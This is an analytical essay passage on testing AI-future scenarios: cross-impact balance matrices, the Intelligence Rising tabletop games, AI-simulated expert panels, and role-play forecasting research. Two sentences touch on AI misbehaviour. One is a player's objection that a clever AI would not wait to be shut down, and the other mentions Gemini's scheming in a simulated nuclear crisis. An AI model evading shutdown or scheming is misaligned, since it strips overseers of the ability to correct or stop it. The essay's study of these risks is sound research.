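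The screening also compares conditions in 2030, not the events that lead to them. Wide use of unsafe AI might be possible in 2030 if nothing terrible has happened yet. If an AI agent killed four hundred people in 2028, the same outcome would require customers to have come back within two years. GO-Science asked its writers to consider how each world could come about, but only when they wrote the stories, after the screening. The reactions therefore depended on the writers' judgment, except for the UK government's, which the scenarios leave out on purpose.

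### Adding up the pressures

Cross-impact balance analysis goes further by scoring how strongly each outcome favors or hinders the others. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed it in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Experts usually give scores from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favors). To test a scenario, one adds up the scores that each possible outcome receives from the scenario's outcomes for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no alternative outcome has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

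*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives the example of five people who can each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion. Tom, for example, thinks highly of Helen, and Ray likes to contradict Max. Of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of opinions, only two are consistent. In one, nobody has an opinion. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

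A small matrix can test an AI story in the same way. Each row shows how one outcome affects public concern and the rules on AI. The scores are invented, and the incidents are taken as given.

| | High concern | Low concern | Strong rules | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incidents | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden incidents | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| High concern | | | +2 | −2 |
| Low concern | | | −1 | +1 |

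In a story with visible incidents, low concern and weak rules, the incidents give high concern a total of +2 and low concern −2, so low concern fails. The weak rules pass, because low concern gives them +1 and gives strong rules −1. The matrix thus locates the fault in the low concern. Weak rules would be no surprise if people were this calm, but the story doesn't explain why they are calm.

If the incidents are hidden, low concern scores +1 and high concern scores −1. Weak and strong rules also score +1 and −1, so the same passive public and government are now consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other one that passes the check has visible incidents, high concern and strong rules.

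Now add a race with rivals, also taken as given, which scores +3 for weak rules and −3 for strong ones. With visible incidents and high concern, the totals for the rules become:

strong rules: 2 − 3 = −1

weak rules: −2 + 3 = +1

The race explains how weak rules pass despite a frightened public, but not why concern would stay low after visible incidents, so the original story is still implausible. A writer can keep the weak rules but has to show public anger about them.

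The verdict depends on how strong the race is. At ±2 instead of ±3, strong and weak rules would tie at zero and both would pass. At ±1, only strong rules would pass. Two experts who differ by two points on the strength of the race with China could reach opposite conclusions about Congress, even if they agree on everything else.

Sleepwalk bias can also get into the scores. Suppose the person filling in the matrix doesn't think of the public's reaction and scores visible incidents 0 for both high and low concern. The two levels of concern then tie, so the original story passes the check. An omitted reaction is just as hard to notice in a table of numbers as in a story, and the arithmetic makes the result look more objective than it is.

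Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, offer a partial remedy for doubtful scores. They record how confident the panel is in each score, then run the analysis many times with randomly varied scores. The standard deviation ranges from 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence to 1.5 for those with the lowest. If the race's score of 3 varied along a bell curve with the larger standard deviation, and all the other scores stayed fixed, weak rules would pass in about 75 percent of runs. With the smaller standard deviation, they would pass practically every time.

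In Ross and Ross's method, a single AI model plays all five experts. For a study of Germany's energy transition, these simulated experts debated 15 factors with three outcomes each, which allow about 14 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can look up why the panel chose a score. Using a model makes a large matrix much easier to fill in, but five experts played by one model may all overlook the same reaction. Ross and Ross mention using several models instead. They also caution that a consistent scenario doesn't necessarily make a coherent story, and that the method doesn't model a sudden break in how the whole system works.

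The basic method also leaves out time. Weimer-Jehle describes how to correct a failed scenario by repeatedly moving outcomes toward the ones with the highest totals. Without the race, the story with visible incidents, low concern and weak rules takes two steps to correct. Concern rises, and then the rules become strong. These steps have an order but no duration, so the law could take five weeks or five years. The same scenarios pass whether all the factors adjust at once or the fastest adjusts first. The method therefore omits the response lag, which is what matters most when a danger doubles every four months.

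A scenario that fails the check may still happen. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the public stays calm after visible incidents and that this leads to a catastrophe. Anyone who discards the scenario as inconsistent removes that risk from the estimate. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to versions of cross-impact analysis that don't use probabilities for a similar reason. People who assess risks usually want estimates that may be too high but not too low.

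### What the method found in climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios built around four main storylines about population, technology and the economy, and researchers used them widely. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored these storylines with cross-impact balances and found that some were much less internally consistent than others.

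They also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations, and found that the IPCC's set underrepresented one kind of future with very high carbon emissions. So the check exposed a neglected scenario as well as faults in existing ones, and the neglected scenario was a bleak one. Someone who applied the check to AI scenarios shouldn't assume that the missing ones would be those in which governments prevent disaster.

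### Giving each actor a player

In a role-playing exercise, different people play the main actors and spend a few hours looking for good moves. This partly automates the equilibrium test, because a player who sees a better move can make it. The organizers get a story and, if they keep notes, a record of who reacted to what.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The exercise simulates a race toward "radically transformative AI", which would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and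 decides what AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice.

Governments usually reacted, but late. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies automated jobs on a large scale or closed in on the most advanced AI. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early, then moved on to other goals. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

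Other reactions were strong and made things worse. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret. A writer working alone might easily have had the losing side accept defeat and the signatories keep their word.

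No team in any of the 43 games delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all of them. Many of the players knew about AI risk, and the company teams often lectured governments on safety. This could show how strong the pressure of a race is. But players may also release the AI because they want to see how the game ends, and because a bad dice roll kills no one in real life.

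Part of the governments' slowness comes from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. With two policy actions per turn, an American president gets only four in a full term. The games are therefore better evidence of what happens when governments are short of attention than of whether they will be. A version introduced in 2023 includes a "policy tree" based on research into AI governance, but none of the 43 games used it. Comparing the two versions would help show whether the government players lacked time or just ideas.

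Most of the actors in the earlier table have no player. Early trials included other teams, but those that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome, so the designers dropped them. The facilitator and the dice stand in for voters, Congress and the courts. This makes the game playable, but insurers, customers and neighbors react only if somebody thinks of them. The game also has no team for California, New York or Illinois, although these states have passed most of America's binding rules on advanced AI.

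The findings also rest heavily on memory. Facilitators filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 games, and the three facilitators who supplied the findings had helped design the game. They mostly write "usually" or "in quite a few games" instead of giving counts.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. In its game, somebody plays the AIs, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll determines whether the final AI is safe. A human player can object, as the MIRI researcher did about Agent-4, that a clever AI wouldn't wait in its data center for a committee to shut it down. Data on how often and how early the players acting as president slowed AI down would be especially useful for judging sleepwalk bias.

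In some newer exercises, AI models are the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. It compares Claude's handling of escalation to sophisticated human behavior, GPT's optimism to wishful thinking, and Gemini's scheming to that of real leaders. Models can play hundreds of games, which would produce the counts that the human exercises lack. But if three models play the same president with different temperaments, the choice of model partly determines the outcome. The paper says the value of such simulations depends on establishing where models do and don't reason like people.

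### Do players predict real officials?

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at playing a president. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic. But they noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Players differed a great deal in how they played a new Republican president.

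One pattern they saw in the games soon came true. In October 2024, they wrote that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted AI agreements and policy. Three months later, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. This is only weak evidence that the games can predict real events, because the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, such as a pay dispute, and asked what the parties would decide. People using their own judgment were right 28 percent of the time, and game theorists 37 percent. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64 percent of the time.

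Imagining oneself in each role seems to be much less useful than acting it out with others. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked naval postgraduate students to think through the roles in nine conflicts before predicting the decisions. The students were right 31 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. Filling in a table of actors alone is therefore probably a poor way to predict what each will do. The table can still reveal an unexplained reaction in a story, which is an easier task.

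Those conflicts had a few parties and a short list of possible decisions. A story about AI may depend on a dozen decisions over several years, some by people who haven't yet taken office. Suppose it depends on only five, and role-play gets each one right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Role-play will then get all five right about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). That is far better than guessing, which would get all five right about 0.2 percent of the time if each guess had a 28 percent chance of being right, but the story will still usually be wrong.

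Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances don't seem to have faced a comparable test. Schweizer and Kriegler measured whether the IPCC's assumptions were consistent with each other, not whether they came true. GO-Science gave its scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. In "AI Disappoints", one of the five scenarios that experts chose in 2023, AI improves more slowly than many expected. The 2026 update reports that AI's abilities have advanced dramatically, but that doesn't refute the set, which was meant to cover very different futures.

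In 2030, though, someone could check which of the original 32 combinations is closest to the real world, allowing for whatever the UK government has done by then. If that combination is one of the 19 the officials screened out, they ruled out a pair of outcomes that could coexist.
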